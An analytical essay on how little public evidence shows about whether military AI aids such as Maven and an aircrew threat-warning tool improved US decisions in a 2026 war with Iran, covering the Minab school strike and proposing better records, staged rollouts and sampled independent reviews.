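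Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March that AI tools helped leaders make smarter decisions faster than the enemy could react, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). DefenseScoop noted that Cooper did not name the tools. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, called Maven "revolutionary" because officers could go from finding a target to striking it in one system. In a news report that Jewish World Review reposted, anonymous people familiar with the operations said Claude was working well. These people know far more than outsiders do, but Cooper and Stanley were describing their own campaign and software. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

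The most common evidence for Maven is the pace of the strikes. CSIS describes the first day's 1,000 targets as ten times what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry describe the pace as more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These comparisons conflict unless the pace was far more than double, because staffs in 2003 would otherwise have managed several times what CSIS thinks was possible without Maven. Staffs also prepare many targets before a war begins, and they can strike only as many as their aircraft and missiles allow. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, although the staff still had Maven. The number of strikes is therefore a poor measure of how much the software sped up planning, and it doesn't show whether the staff chose the right targets.

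### Twenty people in place of 2,000

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that a targeting team of about 20 people matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

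The older team worked in a real war, while the exercises ended with live fire at practice targets. Satellites and networks also improved in the two decades between them, so Maven may not account for all of the gain. Probasco does not say which measure of performance the small team matched. The study was mainly about how the Army built the system, and its researchers relied on interviews and a visit to one exercise. They left out details of Maven's use because the system was still in service. Even if the comparison is fair, matching the earlier team with fewer people saves labour without improving decisions, though that is still a large benefit if the other 1,980 people can do something else.

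Two years later, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, repeated the figure and argued that similar gains were possible in ammunition supply and air mission planning. They relied on news stories and Central Command's own statements to link Maven to the pace of Epic Fury, so their study is not independent confirmation that Maven worked in the war. They acknowledged that secrecy limits what they know about current systems.

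Army leaders hope units with Maven will eventually make 1,000 decisions an hour to strike or dismiss a target. If a team of 20 did this, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. Probasco's study gives some reason to think soldiers would notice bad advice, since operators switched off algorithms when they saw accuracy fall. But interviews can reveal only the failures somebody noticed, and those operators were not making 1,000 decisions an hour.

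### A warning tool for aircrews

Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, made the strongest public claim about results. He told a Senate committee in May 2026 that an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" over the previous 60 days (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*). A small team built the tool after realising on the first day that drones and other aircraft were at risk. It converts Top Secret intelligence about threats into a form crews with Secret clearance may see, then sends it to cockpits and drone control stations. Conley said this takes two or three seconds, compared with 20 to 30 minutes when people handled every step.

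This could help because an aircraft flying at 200 miles an hour covers about 83 miles in 25 minutes, easily enough to enter the range of a missile battery before the warning arrives. In three seconds it covers less than 300 yards. The tool also solves a narrow problem, so its success has fewer other explanations than the success of a whole campaign.

Conley said the command had data to support the claim but did not present it. The number of aircraft saved depends on what would have happened without the tool. Suppose crews turned away from a threat 100 times after a warning, and each aircraft would otherwise have had a 5 per cent chance of being shot down. The tool would then have saved about five aircraft, not 100. The command could reasonably estimate the number from its own records by counting how often an aircraft would have come within range before a warning sent the old way reached it.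 It should also count false warnings and any secrets that the software released by mistake.

### Success without game victories

Neither Maven nor Conley's tool reached commanders because it could play a game at a superhuman level. If either improved decisions, then an AI can be useful without winning games. Both mostly find, sort and deliver information, as does software that warns of a fuel shortage. Chess and Go players don't have to find information about the position, because they can already see the whole board.

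Game victories could still be evidence that an AI is useful to decision-makers. Suppose that, for some planning task, eight in ten aids built on champion agents improve decisions, compared with four in ten other aids. An aid built on a champion agent would then be twice as likely to be useful, though many other aids would be useful too. Nobody can estimate the real figures from Epic Fury, because no champion agent advised a comparable staff.

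A game champion's skill would be most relevant to choosing a series of attacks while Iran adapted to them, but public accounts contain little about whether AI helped with that. Finding targets faster does not resolve the journalist Shashank Joshi's criticism, cited by Defense One, that the targeting was excellent as an operation but lacked a "causal mechanism" connecting the targets to the aims of the war.

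### Why wartime results are hard to interpret

The software's advice may have contributed little to a successful strike. The United States had far stronger forces than Iran, so a mediocre plan could still succeed. Officers may also have corrected bad advice before acting on it. If the Pentagon judges the software only by the result, it credits the software with the officers' corrections.

The public is also more likely to hear about tools that seemed to work. Technical experts at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies, prototyped dozens of apps during the war (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). If 40 prototypes were all useless but each had a 5 per cent chance of appearing to help by luck, there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one would look like a success. The apparent successes therefore need a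 second test, as does the best tool in DASH 3.

Officials also often cite heavy use. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports that classified use of Maven rose by 89 per cent from one month to the next during Epic Fury. Peak daily use of tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write, rose by 4,425 per cent to about 20 billion. The Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what this activity produced. Token counts rise when staff get useful answers and ask for more, but also when bad answers make them ask again.

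*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven had more than 100,000 users by September. This is weak evidence of benefit, because people tend to abandon useless software if they have a choice. But many users may have no alternative, since Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to an official quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

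### The school in Minab

Two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab on the first day of the campaign. Between 150 and 175 people were reportedly killed, most of them children. The building had once belonged to the military base next door but was fenced off from it some time between 2013 and 2016. Defense One reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change.

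In March, officials told The New York Times that human error was a more likely cause of the strike than new technology. Later reports gave AI a larger role. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article, summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials blamed overreliance on AI, but also flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts, which the newsletter's headline leaves out. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) says Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, believed that a person made the final decision. Pentagon policy requires people to select every target, so a human decision would not show whether AI contributed.

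Defense One argues that Maven let the staff move faster than it could check the information. This is plausible, but the intelligence had been out of date for about a decade, so haste cannot be the whole explanation. A slower staff might have made the same mistake. NATO mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, long before Maven existed. To judge the AI's role, investigators need to know what Maven displayed, whether it had recent images of the school, and how long anyone spent checking.

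Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software that compares old target records with new images might well have caught this error. The command could test such software on a mix of accurate records and records of buildings known to have changed use, and count how many of each it flags.

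### Earlier strikes in Syria and Somalia

An AI can also detect an object correctly and still contribute to a bad decision. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a 2019 strike near the Syrian village of Barisha, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Even if his account is true, the detection would count as a success in a test of accuracy, because the vehicle was there.

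Shabibi also examined American strikes in Somalia, where Maven's algorithms arrived in December 2017. Civilian harm increased after that, and Shabibi found no evidence that the AI had reduced it. But the military keeps secret how many strikes used Maven, so the analysis compares two periods instead of strikes with and without AI. The Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia earlier in 2017, which alone could have increased the harm. This is good reason to doubt claims that AI made the strikes safer, but it doesn't show that AI made them more dangerous.

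### Better records

The most useful change would be to save the AI's advice before anyone acts on it, together with the time, the software version and the information the system had. Otherwise, people may remember the advice as better or worse than it was. The advice also has to be specific enough to be proved wrong. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) retells the story of King Croesus, who attacked Persia after an oracle told him he would destroy a great empire, and destroyed his own. A prediction that a strike will "degrade" an enemy is almost as hard to prove wrong as the oracle's, but reviewers can check a prediction that a radar has an 80 per cent chance of staying silent for 48 hours.

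Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional hearing in September that it can be difficult to reconstruct how a complex AI produced a recommendation. Oliverio (2026) reports the testimony in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. With saved inputs, analysts could at least test the system as they would a game-playing agent, by changing one fact at a time. They could also give old requests to a new model, which matters because the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal in March after a dispute over its terms of use. Kane and Chaudhry add that the Pentagon's strategy calls for adopting leading models within 30 days of their release.

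Records should also show when officers reject advice, why, and how long they spent on it. Anna Mysyshyn, a researcher on AI governance, told the same hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". The share of advice that officers reject does not demonstrate it either, because it leaves out the bad advice they accept. Suppose officers reject 50 of 1,000 recommendations, and later review finds that 40 of those 50 were bad. If reviewers also find 60 bad recommendations among the 950 that officers accepted, the officers caught only 40 per cent of the bad advice.

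Even this record would miss good options the software never displayed. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that such systems shape the available choices before a person sees them. The record should therefore include options the software ranked too low to show.

Armed forces can create a comparison group by introducing an aid to units in stages. They can rarely equip every unit at once, so choosing the order at random need not delay the rollout. Ammunition supply would be a good place to start, because analysts can count how often artillery units run short. With few units, a useless aid can look effective by chance. If two of four units get it first, those two will show the largest improvements one time in six. If four of eight get it first, the chance falls to one in 70. Units that share ammunition should get the aid together, because one unit's improvement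 could otherwise leave another short.

Independent reviewers could examine a random sample of strike decisions afterwards. They should see what the staff knew at the time, but not the outcome or whether AI gave advice. The sample has to be large to find rare errors. If 13 of Epic Fury's 13,000 targets were civilian sites chosen by mistake, a random sample of 500 would have only about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one. Reviewers would need a sample of about 2,700 for a 95 per cent chance. They could review fewer cases if they sampled more heavily near homes and schools and adjusted for this when estimating the overall error rate.

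Following CSET's guidance would provide some of the people and records needed for this work. Its 2025 study of AI for military decision-making recommends regularly certifying units that use these systems, sharing performance data with testers, and appointing an officer in each unit to document AI failures. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also want evaluation teams at the major commands. Most of the records would have to stay secret, but reviewers with security clearance could publish error rates and sample sizes without identifying targets.
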